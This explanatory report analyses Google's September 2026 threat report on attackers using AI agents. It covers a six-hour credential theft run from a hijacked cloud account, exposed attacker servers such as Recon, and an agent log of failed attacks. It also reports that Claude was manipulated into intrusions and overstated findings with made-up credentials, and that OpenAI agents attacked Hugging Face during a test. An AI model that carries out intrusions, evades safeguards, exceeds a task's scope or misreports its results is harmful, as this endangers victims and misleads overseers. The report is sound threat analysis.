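# Google's September 2026 report on hackers using AI agents

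## What Google published and where its evidence comes from

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a recurring report by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hacking groups. It covers how hackers misuse artificial intelligence, including Google's own model, Gemini, and other companies' tools. The main claim of the 8 September 2026 issue, "From Prompting to Autonomy: The Evolution of Adversarial AI", is that attackers have moved beyond asking AI models questions and now hand them whole stretches of an attack. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, GTIG acknowledges that hackers have long automated their work with scripts, but says that groups are "creating highly autonomous systems capable of reasoning through complex tasks", which make decisions "without the need for human oversight".

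*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the attackers as espionage groups, ordinary criminals and people running influence campaigns, with some of the state-backed activity coming from China, Russia and Iran. Google's report also describes attackers stealing companies' own AI models and source code, and running up bills on other people's AI accounts. Most of the press coverage focused on a criminal campaign that collected thousands of passwords and access keys in under six hours.

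The September report is the third-quarter issue, but most of what it describes is older. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), it covers activity that GTIG tracked in the second quarter, April to June. Much of it was therefore between ten weeks and five months old at publication. This delay seems normal for the series, since the February issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the last quarter of 2025.

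### GTIG, Mandiant and the UNC numbers

GTIG follows hacking groups over time, studies their tools and publishes what it finds. Much of its best material comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Organisations that discover a break-in call Mandiant to work out how the attackers got in and what they took. Google says Mandiant spends more than 450,000 hours a year on these investigations. Google also owns VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files on a very large scale.

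Many of the groups in the report have names like UNC6508. UNC stands for "uncategorised". Analysts use it for activity that seems related, for example because it shares servers or malware, but that they have not yet tied to a named group such as APT27, which Google connects to China. A UNC number is little indication of how well Google knows the people behind it. UNC1069, a financially motivated North Korean actor, has been active since at least 2018, and UNC6780 is Google's number for a criminal group that others call TeamPCP or Altered Spider.

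The label "China-linked" should also be read with care. GTIG, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes UNC6508's choice of American research institutions as "aligned with the strategic interests of the People's Republic of China". That is an inference from who the targets were, and it does not show that a government gave an order.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, called the attack lifecycle. An attacker usually starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the target's computers are exposed to the internet, what software they run and who works there. The attacker then gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who falls for a trick. Once inside, the attacker installs something to maintain access, looks for more credentials and uses them to reach other machines. The attacker then pursues the goal of the intrusion,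 which may be copying data, demanding a ransom, wrecking systems or just using the victim's computers. Attackers skip stages when they can. For example, someone who finds a working cloud password on a public website doesn't need malware to get in.

Mandiant investigated an attack by UNC1069 on a financial technology firm. According to Google, the attackers made contact through a compromised Telegram account, drew the victim into a fake Zoom meeting and used a ruse known as ClickFix, which gets people to run harmful commands themselves in the belief that they are fixing a fault. They then deployed seven families of malware, some of them built to capture data about the machine and its user. The attackers may also have shown the victim an AI-generated video. Google writes only of "reported usage", probably because a video call leaves investigators much less to examine than a malicious file does.

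AI can help at any of these stages. The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that hackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Some asked for charts of who works in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, which can help them write convincing phishing messages. This kind of help speeds up one stage and leaves a person to do the rest. The September claim is larger because it concerns AI working at several stages of the same attack, leaving less and less for a person to do between them.

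### Script, chatbot and agent

Suppose someone wants a table of the Sunday opening hours of two hundred public libraries.

A script is a fixed list of instructions. This one opens each library's web page, copies the text from a set place and writes it into the table. It is fast and does the same thing every time. If forty libraries have moved their hours to another page, the table will have forty blanks, or telephone numbers where the hours should be, and a person has to find out why and rewrite the script.

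A chatbot gives advice, and a person carries out every action. The person describes the job, the model writes a script, and the person runs it. If the output has forty bad rows, the person pastes them back into the chat and gets a correction. The model may supply nearly all of the skill, but the person has to be at the keyboard for each round.

An AI agent is a model with a goal and tools. To collect library opening hours, for example, it might have a web browser, a way to run code and a folder for files. It makes a plan, opens the first few pages and reads them. If a page doesn't list the hours, the agent tries the contact page or a leaflet that the library has put online. If a website starts refusing its requests, it slows down and tries again later. The person who set the goal can do other things while it works. They may have prepared an agent instruction file, a plain-text file that sets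 out the goal, methods and rules. For a bigger job, they might use a multi-agent framework, software that splits the work among several agents, so that one collects the hours and another checks them.

The agent's ability to recover from failure is what matters to an attacker. Scans break off and defenders block addresses, and until recently a person had to deal with these problems. Google had already described the model in May as "no longer merely a passive advisor but an active participant" in attacks.

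Still, the person in the example chose the task, picked the libraries, supplied the tools and will decide what to do with the table. Google's report mostly uses "autonomous" in the same way, to describe the middle of a job. According to EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), the attacker in the six-hour campaign got into an organisation's cloud systems before giving the chatbot a prompt and written instructions.

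### Five kinds of evidence

Google describes its sources in general terms. CyberInsider lists them as Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of threat actors and activity that Google's platform defences detected. The individual cases rest on at least five kinds of evidence, which do not all support the same conclusions.

Breach investigations are the best evidence that something happened to a real victim. Mandiant's staff can examine the victim's own records and whatever the attackers left behind, and the account of the six-hour campaign comes from this kind of work. But investigators often can't tell how an intrusion began or ended. In February 2026 GTIG reported that UNC2814, a suspected Chinese espionage group, had targeted at least 53 organisations in 42 countries. IMDA's *UNC2814 "GRIDTIDE" Cyber-Espionage Campaign Against Global Telecoms*, an advisory from Singapore's communications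 regulator, says that how the group got in was still under investigation. Google had not directly observed the group taking sensitive data either, and inferred the theft from what similar groups had done before. Mandiant's cases are also a skewed sample, because it works for organisations that noticed a break-in and hired help. Its clients expect discretion, which limits what Google publishes. EconoTimes points out that in the six-hour case Google named neither the attacker nor the victim, gave no exact count of the stolen credentials and did not explain what happened to them.

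Attackers sometimes leave their own servers open to the internet, and researchers who find one can read the files. GTIG found one such server running a reconnaissance platform called Recon, with instruction files for its agents. Files like these are some of the best evidence of how attackers set up their agents, because they weren't written for an audience. They are less useful for identifying the operator or establishing how a particular victim lost their data. They also come disproportionately from careless operators, who may not work the way more skilled ones do.

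Google can also review the logs of its own AI accounts to see what suspicious users typed, including plans that came to nothing and so left no trace at any victim. SiliconANGLE gives an example from the September report: an alleged China-linked espionage group used Gemini to help design a system that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion on its own. GTIG saw only attempts to build the system, and Google shut down the assets behind the project. This is good evidence of intent but weaker evidence that the project ended, because Google can follow such work only on its own services. Mitchell, for example, mentions another China-linked group that put its questions to several models.

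Other companies have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attackers' use of its own model, Claude, in operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. No company's logs cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that, by July, such models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading commercial ones. GTIG suspects that UNC6508 has already run one inside its victims' cloud systems. AI providers cannot monitor a model running there, as The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) explains.

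dev.ua's *Hackers are creating AI frameworks for mass credential theft*, which retells an article from the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that Google said Gemini caught most attempts at abuse early. Google can only count the attempts it recognised, so it doesn't know what share of all attempts Gemini caught early.

Malware analysis means taking a malicious program apart to see what it can do. The May issue describes one such program, PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones. It sends a description of what is on the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which returns the next tap or swipe. Google's analysts could reconstruct that loop from the code. They could not tell from the code what the attackers wanted it for, because the program receives its goal separately while running, so they wrote that it was "likely designed" for several uses. Analysts can also rarely tell from code alone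 how many victims there were.

Analysts also try to judge from a program's style whether an AI wrote it. In May, GTIG reported on a criminal group's code for exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped, partly because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The inference seems reasonable, but it isn't proof, and a careful attacker could delete these clues.

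Finally, GTIG watches criminal marketplaces. Mitchell reports that average prices for stolen access to AI services more than doubled during 2026, which Google links to rising demand. Prices could also have risen because AI companies were closing stolen accounts faster, leaving fewer to sell. Advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but give little evidence of whether the goods work or what buyers do with them.

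Google has commercial reasons both to emphasise the threat and to play down Gemini's part in it. It sells security services, and *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a Google post that accompanied the November tracker, promotes a Gemini-based defence product alongside the news of autonomous attacks. Google also sells Gemini, and presumably doesn't want it to be known as a tool for hackers. These interests are no reason to think the cases are invented, but they are a reason to give more weight to the details of a case than to the adjectives Google uses to describe it.

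### What Google had not seen

GTIG limited its own claim, but press accounts differ on how broad that limit was. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) reports that Google had not observed an attack on a real target that was autonomous from start to finish. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that Google had not seen threat actors run systems that both discover zero-days and exploit them against real targets without human help. The difference matters because most attackers don't need a zero-day. If an agent broke in with a stolen password and completed the theft without human help, that would contradict the broader statement but not the narrower one.

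How reassuring either is depends on the evidence behind it. Google might well have no record of an attack if the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers and the victim never noticed, or never called Mandiant. Even with a full set of the victim's logs, an investigator may struggle to tell whether a person approved each step. But GTIG sees a great many intrusions and had a strong incentive to announce the first fully autonomous one, so its failure to find any by September is some evidence against such attacks. Our best guess is that they were rare in the second quarter of 2026, rather than that there were none.

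The limit also applies only to threat actors. More than a month before the report, OpenAI acknowledged that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test and, PBS reports, had concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and Hugging Face took days to detect the attack. No criminal or government was involved, so the episode does not contradict Google's statement, but it suggests that a lack of ability in AI agents was not the main thing holding attackers back. Google's wording had changed by 16 November, when the company published the next issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

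## Incident response: a credential theft campaign built in under six hours

The best-known case in Google's September report is a break-in that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker with suspected financial motives took over an organisation's cloud account, ran AI agents there and collected thousands of credentials belonging to others. Planning and building the campaign and collecting the credentials took less than six hours. The case provides much of the support for Google's claim about autonomy, because the agents worked against real targets and got results.

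### The break-in

A cloud account lets an organisation rent computers, storage and network addresses from a provider such as Google or Amazon, and start or stop them within minutes. An intruder who controls the account can do the same at the organisation's expense.

The attacker took over the account before bringing in the agents, but neither SiliconANGLE nor EconoTimes explains how. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), 83% of compromises had identity compromise behind them, which usually means that an intruder logs in with someone else's credentials. A stolen password or key is therefore the most likely explanation here, but that is a guess from the general pattern. The attacker may instead have got in through unpatched software, as the same report describes attackers exploiting a flaw in popular software within days of its disclosure.

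ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by saying that AI agents also carried out the break-in and that everything happened within the six hours. It later says the attacker compromised the cloud in order to deploy the agents, which agrees with the other accounts. Google's sentence, quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, covers planning, building and executing the credential theft, but not the break-in. The safest reading is that a person got into the account, perhaps with ordinary tools, and that the agents started work after that.

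### What the attacker supplied

The attacker gave the agents an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instruction files. Software developers use coding chatbots to write programs. Many of these chatbots can also run the code they write, read the error messages and try again, which lets them work as agents.

ITPro calls the prompt "simple", but that seems to be the journalist's own word, since the sentence SecurityWeek quotes has only "a prompt". Even if the prompt was short, we could infer little from that about how much expertise the attacker needed, because the detailed guidance was in the instruction files. The attacker had these preconfigured files ready before the agents started, and they served as playbooks for the operation. They probably covered which weaknesses to look for, how to run a scan, where to put the results and what to do after a failure. The attacker may have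 written them, bought them or had an AI model draft them.

Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* names two of these files. CyberInsider lists files with the same names among those on the exposed Recon server, which it treats as a separate discovery. Techzine probably merged the two cases. Nothing else in the coverage supports treating Recon's files as evidence of what this attacker told the agents.

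Google calls the result an autonomous, multi-agent framework. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker assembled it from the chatbot, the prompt and the instructions. It may have been little more than an ordinary coding tool with good playbooks, rather than the large, purpose-built system Google's term suggests. The number of agents and how they divided the work are not public.

### What the agents did

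The agents mainly managed the scans. A vulnerability scan sends requests to many machines and checks the replies for signs of a known weakness, such as outdated software or a password file left where outsiders can read it. The agents ran this as a pipeline, in which each program's output becomes the next program's input. One program might find machines, another test them for weaknesses, and another extract and store any credentials. The attacker supplied the aim and the playbook. It is unclear who chose which machines to scan.

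The agents also fixed errors while the campaign was running. Pipelines like this often break, for example because a program is missing a component, a target replies in an unexpected format, or a disk fills up. Judging by the press coverage, Google's published description does not seem to include an example of an error the agents fixed. They may have corrected mistakes in their own code, or they may have found a new approach when a target's defences stopped them, which would be much more impressive.

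The agents' other task was to change network addresses. Every request on the internet carries a numerical IP address that shows where to send the reply. Defenders often block an address that sends too many requests, so attackers switch to another, which is called IP rotation. This is the least remarkable part of the case, because conventional software can change address on a timer or after a set number of refusals. ITPro writes that the agents executed "IP rotation logic", which could mean that they followed a rule of this kind from the playbook.

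The attacker made the larger decisions, such as whether to steal credentials, which cloud account to use as a base and, presumably, what to do with the proceeds. It is harder to tell where the plan came from. According to Google, the attacker used the chatbot and the instructions to plan the campaign, so some of the plan may have come from the model and some from existing playbooks.

Press accounts also differ on how closely anyone supervised the work. SiliconANGLE writes that troubleshooting and address changes ran without an operator. Mitchell describes "little manual input". CyberInsider and Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, rule out only continuous or constant human input. These descriptions can all be true, since someone may have checked in every half hour to adjust the instructions without having to fix errors or change addresses. That person would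 still have done far less than someone typing every command, but the word "autonomous" suggests that nobody was there.

### Why the traffic looked legitimate

The agents ran on computers inside the victim's cloud, so their requests came from addresses that belonged to a real organisation's account. Many defensive systems assess a request partly by its origin, and are suspicious of addresses that have a history of attacks or belong to a hosting company known for tolerating criminals. Addresses at a large cloud provider usually don't raise suspicion, because many ordinary websites, apps and business services run there. A defender who blocked the provider's whole range would also cut off customers and suppliers.

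The arrangement also makes it easy to change addresses, because a cloud customer can usually give up one address and get another within minutes. This may be how the agents rotated addresses while still appearing legitimate, although Google's public description, as reported in the press, doesn't explain how they did it. eSecurity Planet adds that attackers who work from a victim's cloud don't have to build their own infrastructure. They also leave a weaker trail, because anyone who traces the scans back first reaches an organisation that was itself broken into.

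Only the address made the requests look legitimate. A defender could still have recognised them as scans from their content or number. Mass scanning is also hard to hide from the owner of the cloud account, since it means new machines, a lot of outgoing traffic and a larger bill. How the owner discovered the intrusion is not public.

The victims therefore included both the organisation whose cloud account the attacker used as a base and the people and organisations whose credentials the agents collected. Google calls these credentials "third-party", which more likely means that they belonged to outsiders than that they were keys the first organisation held for other companies' services. The attacker already controlled that organisation's account, and would have had little need to scan for vulnerabilities or keep changing addresses just to read files in it.

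These outsiders may have mistaken the campaign for an ordinary scan or not noticed it at all. They were not necessarily Mandiant's clients, and they may not have known that they had lost anything. A credential is also worth more to a thief than most other data because it gives access to another system. The thief can log in with it, sell it, or use it to take over another cloud account and start again.

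### How much of it was new

According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers thought that the techniques already existed, and that the campaign mattered because of how quickly and independently the agents combined them. Criminals were scanning the internet for weak machines, collecting passwords in bulk and hiding behind other people's computers long before language models could write code.

The agents' independence was not entirely new either. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes an operation from September 2025, more than six months earlier, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into trying to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. The model carried out attacks itself rather than only giving advice. The 2026 campaign differed mainly in its attacker, apparently a criminal after money,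 and in its wider spread. Its agents collected whatever credentials they could find instead of pursuing a short list of chosen targets.

This difference may help explain why the agents did well. Anthropic's report on the 2025 operation, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which used up some of the time they had saved.

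An agent's mistakes matter much less in bulk credential theft than in targeted espionage. If the agent misjudges one machine, there are thousands of others. A simple test can usually show whether a password works, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. A spy who wants one ministry's archive has fewer chances, and a clumsy mistake may alert the target. The six-hour campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can help with broad, repetitive theft, but weaker evidence that they can manage a slow, careful intrusion into a well-defended network.

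According to ITPro and SecurityWeek, Google said that AI allowed the attacker to operate at a scale more typical of larger and better-resourced groups. This would be important if true, but it depends on the attacker being small, and the press accounts give no estimate of how many people were involved. A single person with conventional scanning software can also reach a very large number of machines.

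Mitchell quotes Google making a stronger claim of novelty, in which it called one operation "a critical evolution in threat actor methodology". Google contrasted the operation with infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords from the computers they infect. The article does not make clear whether Google meant Recon or another operation.

Speed matters to defenders even when every technique is old. As Morris points out, defence depends partly on the time attackers spend moving between tasks, and agents can shorten those pauses. An attack that began at 10 p.m. and took under six hours would end before 4 a.m., when many organisations have few security staff at work. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told The Hacker News that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", which is a plausible prediction.

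The published evidence supports the claim about independence better than the claim about speed. Google described particular tasks that the agents handled without help, but it gave only one figure for speed, and readers need to know more about what that figure covers.

### What Google left out

It is unclear when the six hours started or ended. If they began with the first prompt, as Google's sentence suggests, they exclude the break-in and the preparation of the instruction files. If the attacker had spent three weeks testing and improving those files, "built in under six hours" would describe only the last part of the work. It would be much more worrying if the attacker had downloaded them that afternoon, because almost anyone could do the same.

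How the campaign ended is just as uncertain. The agents may have finished their list of targets, the attacker may have stopped them, or the organisation may have noticed and shut them out. If defenders ended the campaign, six hours is how long the attacker kept access, and the agents might have collected much more with another day. It is also unclear how much of the time went to building the pipeline and how much to running it. Building it in one hour and running it for five would be impressive programming, while the reverse would mean the agents programmed more slowly but collected credentials much faster.

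Google does not appear to have compared the six hours with the time skilled people would have needed, which is probably the most important omission. An experienced criminal with a working set of scanning tools might start a similar campaign in an hour or two, while someone writing everything from scratch might need several days. The agents may therefore have saved days or no time at all, depending on the comparison. Either way, they would have saved labour, since the attacker could do other things while they worked.

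"Thousands" of credentials might mean entries in a file, different credentials, or credentials that still worked. As a hypothetical example, if the agents produced a list of 4,000 entries, a quarter were duplicates and half of the rest had expired, the attacker would have 1,500 working credentials. The number of victims could be far smaller still, because one badly configured server can expose many keys at once. At an average of 15 per server, those 1,500 credentials would have come from only 100 machines.

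The reliability of the count also depends on whether Mandiant examined the stolen data and counted the credentials itself or relied on a total that the agents recorded. Anthropic's experience in 2025, when Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work, is a good reason to distrust an agent's own total. Testing thousands of stolen passwords would raise legal problems for an investigator, so Mandiant may not know how many of them worked.

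The press accounts do not name the chatbot either. If it was a commercial service, its safeguards evidently failed, and the company that ran it may have had a record of the whole campaign and a chance to stop it. No company would have had that chance if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Google named Gemini in some other cases, including the China-linked group's attempt to design an intrusion system. It may not have named the chatbot here because the attacker used another company's product, because investigators could not tell which one it was, or because Google preferred not to say.

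The report's least surprising omission is the name of the cloud account's owner, because Mandiant's clients expect discretion. But even the organisation's industry and size would help, since running mass scans unnoticed is much easier from a small firm's neglected account than from a bank's.

Google did not name the attacker. SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP (UNC6780), probably by mistake. The Hacker News attributes it to an unnamed group and discusses TeamPCP separately, as does Mitchell. Google also calls the attacker's motive "suspected". It would have had little reason to do so if the attacker were TeamPCP, because it already describes how that group makes money from stolen credentials, by selling them or working with extortion gangs.

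The campaign's harm beyond the cost to the owner of the cloud account cannot be estimated without knowing whether the attacker sold the credentials, used them in further break-ins or lost them when the campaign ended.

### What one investigation can establish

An investigator of a cloud account breach usually has several kinds of records. The provider's logs can show which user started a machine or changed a permission, when, and from which address. Network records can show which outside machines the rented computers contacted. The disks may still hold the instruction files, the code the agents wrote and the lists of stolen credentials. Some coding tools also keep a transcript of each session on the machine where they run, and an investigator who recovers one can follow the work almost step by step.

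Google's description of the prompt and the playbooks suggests that Mandiant recovered at least some of these files. With matching times from the logs, investigators could work out the order of the break-in, the building of the pipeline and the scans, and how long each took. There is little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, that the attacker used AI agents or that the agents collected real credentials.

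It is less clear how Mandiant established that the agents worked alone. ITPro writes that the instructions "enabled" the AI to manage scans, fix errors and change addresses without manual intervention. But an instruction file only shows what the attacker wanted the agents to do. Mandiant would need a transcript or a detailed log to show that the agents did it without anyone typing corrections from another computer. It may well have had such records, but the public cannot check. Mandiant presumably had no access to the attacker's own computer or to the records of most of the third parties. Those third parties would have to examine their own systems to learn whether anyone had used their credentials.

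One case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. To estimate the frequency, Google would have to publish how many intrusions it examined in the quarter, how many left enough evidence to tell whether agents were involved, and how many of those showed signs of agents. The number of hours Mandiant spends on investigations doesn't show what share of them involved agents.

The six-hour campaign was also unusually easy to recognise. The agents ran inside an organisation that called in investigators, and they apparently left files behind. If the attacker had run them from a rented server, the third parties would have seen only scans, which their investigators could easily have attributed to a conventional script. So such campaigns may be more common than the known cases suggest. But Google chose which cases to publish, and a report about autonomy naturally features the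 most autonomous ones. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody outside Google has the information to say which is larger.

Other Google publications make it unlikely that the case was unique. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), also from September, mentions various threat actors deploying agentic tools, including Hexstrike and Strix. But Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, describes the September finding as being about "forward leaning adversaries" who were "beginning to transition" to agents. That sounds like a minority of early adopters, although the same post opens with more recent intrusions in which attackers had used agentic frameworks.

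## Exposed attacker servers: the Recon platform and similar finds

Breach investigations mostly show an attack from the victim's side. Servers that attackers leave exposed show how the attackers work, because attackers use them to store tools and stolen data and to control the machines they have broken into. In 2026, Google and several other firms found exposed servers belonging to attackers who had been using AI agents. The files on these servers help show how much agents do while nobody is typing, which the six-hour case leaves unclear.

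### What an open server can show

The usual mistake is an open directory, a folder whose contents a web server lists for every visitor. Attackers put tools in such folders so that machines they have just broken into can download them. If an attacker shares the wrong folder or doesn't restrict access, outsiders can download everything in it too.

Researchers find some exposed servers by investigating a victim's machine and others by searching for them. *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes how Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence team, noticed a compromised machine contacting a download server, looked up the server and found its directory open. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes how Hunt.io, a firm that tracks attackers' infrastructure, looked for servers that answered requests in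 the same way as known malware servers. Hunt.io found 13, one of which was sharing 2,431 files.

A target list shows whom the attackers meant to attack, including organisations they never breached, which therefore have nothing to investigate. If an agent did some of the work, the server may also hold its session logs, which can record the attacker's instructions, the agent's commands and the results. Trend Micro obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking attacker who used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, between 19 March and 21 April 2026. Its researchers counted 59 times when the agent proposed an improvement nobody had asked for, which they could not have learned from a victim's records.

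An exposed server is weaker evidence of what happened to the targets. Attackers don't necessarily attack everyone on a list or use every tool in a folder, and they delete files. Many of the tools also have legitimate uses in security testing. Hunt.io concluded that it had found a real intrusion because the tools were stored with victims' source code and the attackers' logs.

### Recon

Google's main find of this kind was Recon, an agent platform for reconnaissance that GTIG discovered on an exposed command-and-control server, which attackers use to direct an operation. According to CyberInsider, which gives the fullest press account, the directories held an agent instruction file, a knowledge file, a file on using agents for vulnerability research, a memory folder and a folder for OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents. CyberInsider gives the names of these files but not their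 contents.

The memory folder may be the most informative item. A language model retains nothing between sessions unless software saves text and supplies it again. With a memory folder, an agent can note which machines it has checked and which approaches failed, then read the notes when it resumes, so a person doesn't have to explain the job again each time. If Recon's memory worked this way, its owner probably meant to use it for weeks or months.

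Recon later appeared as a working dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. That figure covers the secrets on the dashboard, and there is no figure for how many passed the check. It is also unclear whether Recon's agents collected them all, since an operator could load secrets bought from other criminals. The press accounts don't name the operator. The large store of cloud and AI keys suggests that the operator wanted to sell or use them, but that is an inference.

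It is unclear whether Recon was connected to the six-hour campaign. CyberInsider writes that GTIG discovered it "separately". International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) describes the two as one case, in which the attackers completed the campaign in under six hours and a dashboard organised the 23,800 secrets. If the two were one operation, Google had the attacker's own files to support its claim that the agents worked alone, and the haul may have been much larger than "thousands" suggests.

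Two separate cases seem more likely. Google would have had little reason to write "thousands" if it had a count of 23,800 for the same theft. The platform also seems to have developed over more than six hours, since GTIG first saw it as a set of files and later as a dashboard. Still, "separately" describes only how GTIG found the server, so the same person could have been behind both.

The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (April 2026) describes the closest published parallel to Recon, a server that held more than 13,000 files in over 150 directories. The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw daily to fix faults, coordinate tasks and improve a system that broke into websites, collected and tested credentials, and picked out the most valuable victims. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Telegram Bots to Track 900+ React2Shell Exploits*, the operator recorded more than 900 successful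 attacks through a single flaw in widely used web software and received a Telegram message for each one. OpenClaw is free to download, so its presence on both servers doesn't suggest that they had the same owner. But Recon may have been run in much the same way, with a person working alongside the agents.

### UAT-10147: fraud and data theft on web servers

Cisco Talos discovered UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking criminal group, in early 2026. The group steals data and commits search engine fraud, in which criminals alter other people's websites to push chosen pages up the search results. Talos found affected servers in Brazil, Bolivia, Canada, China and Vietnam, belonging to governments, universities, and media, technology and gaming organisations. Search engines tend to rank established sites highly, so a ministry's web server is useful for fraud as well as espionage.

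The group had a list of about 170,000 target web addresses, which it had divided into 17 files of roughly 10,000 each to make scanning easier. Talos gives no total for how many the group scanned or breached, and the victims could be a very small fraction of the list.

Much of the group's work was conventional and did not require an agent. The group broke in through publicly known flaws using standard attack software, then usually ran a prepared script to install its malware. In some cases a person set up the malware by hand.

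AI tools also wrote a detailed guide to one kind of attack on Microsoft web servers and tested whether the attack worked. They wrote scripts for its later stages, to check where the attackers could save files, install malware and send back information about the server. The group installed PentestGPT, an AI tool for security testing, on its own server and used it to scan websites and try known attacks, at least one of which succeeded. It also installed DeepAudit, which searches source code for flaws, but Talos did not see the group use any flaw that DeepAudit found.

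The guide includes notes from a real intrusion. According to one, a common way of confirming that an attack had worked gave no useful signal, so the attackers had switched to another. Google describes similar troubleshooting in the six-hour campaign, but it is hard to tell who did it here. Talos credits some of the guide's lessons to the attacker and others to the AI. An agent may have found the problem by experiment, or a person may have found it and asked a model to write it down.

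Talos concludes that AI helps such groups attack at scale with less expertise. The guide is reasonable evidence that they need less expertise, because a less skilled member could follow it. The evidence on scale is weaker, because criminals could already work through very long target lists with ordinary scanners. Talos's term "semi-autonomous" seems about right.

### DeepSeek and Hermes Agent: an agent's failed attacks

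The clearest record of an agent working alone comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates Unit 42's report to 30 July 2026. The operator, a Chinese speaker whom Unit 42 places in the city of Zhuhai, combined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model run commands and take orders over Telegram. The DeepSeek model chose how to use the tools Hermes supplied.

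Unit 42 recovered the log of a session from 7 May and found no operator input after the initial task, although it can't rule out messages missing from the log. The agent first chose a recently published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 Langflow servers through a search engine for internet-connected machines, and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed a setting that the target did not use.

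The agent then decided that Langflow was a poor choice and looked for a better one. It compared how widely people used ten families of products, searched for popular new attack code and settled on n8n, a program for automating office tasks. The search engine listed 647,017 n8n servers worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese servers and found three running vulnerable versions. But the attack needed a web form that accepted files without a login, and the agent had found none by the end of the log.

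The agent breached nothing, but the operator manually used ordinary searches and custom scripts to steal data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and to run commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a programming tool. Attempts on nine other web servers and three VPN systems had no confirmed result. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the automated and manual work. There may have been more victims, because the operator also attacked machines listed in a file and then deleted the file.

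Infosecurity Magazine therefore blurs the main finding when it opens by saying that the attacker used language models to "compromise" systems in Asia, though this could still be partly right. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders for developing attacks, and Unit 42 noticed that those folders matched the successful campaigns. No Codex chat logs survived on the server. The operator may have carried out the break-ins personally with code that an AI had helped to write, in which case "manual" understates AI's part. However, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to this operator.

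Unit 42 argues that the agent came close, because only the targets' settings stopped it. The argument has some merit. If the sample was typical, the full Chinese list contained around 750 n8n servers with vulnerable versions, and a few of those might have had an open form. But the log shows that the agent picked its targets before it reread the attack code and noticed that the attack needed an open form. A competent person would probably have checked the attack's requirements first.

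Unit 42's claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of manual targeting work in minutes is harder to accept. Most of that work was database searches and version checks, which a person with ordinary scripts might have finished in a day. The log does show that an agent could abandon one plan, choose another for sensible reasons and carry on without being told to. This is more than a conventional scanner can do, and it supports Google's description of agents making tactical decisions.

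The motive is unclear. Unit 42 calls the operator opportunistic, and the agent attacked systems inside China indiscriminately, which would be odd for a Chinese spy. However, the operator returned by hand to a Malaysian government body over several days and took more trouble to hide. That resembles espionage, but Unit 42 names no sponsor, and someone who sells stolen access might behave the same way.

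### Claude Code and DeepSeek: government systems in Asia

The case Hunt.io uncovered in June 2026 looks much more like espionage. The servers were in Hong Kong, the attack notes were in simplified Chinese, and Hunt.io had started its search from malware that another firm suspected was linked to China. Hunt.io considers the activity consistent with China-based attackers but does not name a group. It notified the victims on 6 July and waited a week before publishing.

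The attackers scanned more than 5,890 government hosts in ten countries and scored them with a program written for the purpose. The confirmed breaches were far fewer:

- In Thailand, the attackers took over a government administrative system and copied employees' names, positions and national ID numbers.
- In Afghanistan, they stole the source code and passwords of a government application through which citizens submit complaints.
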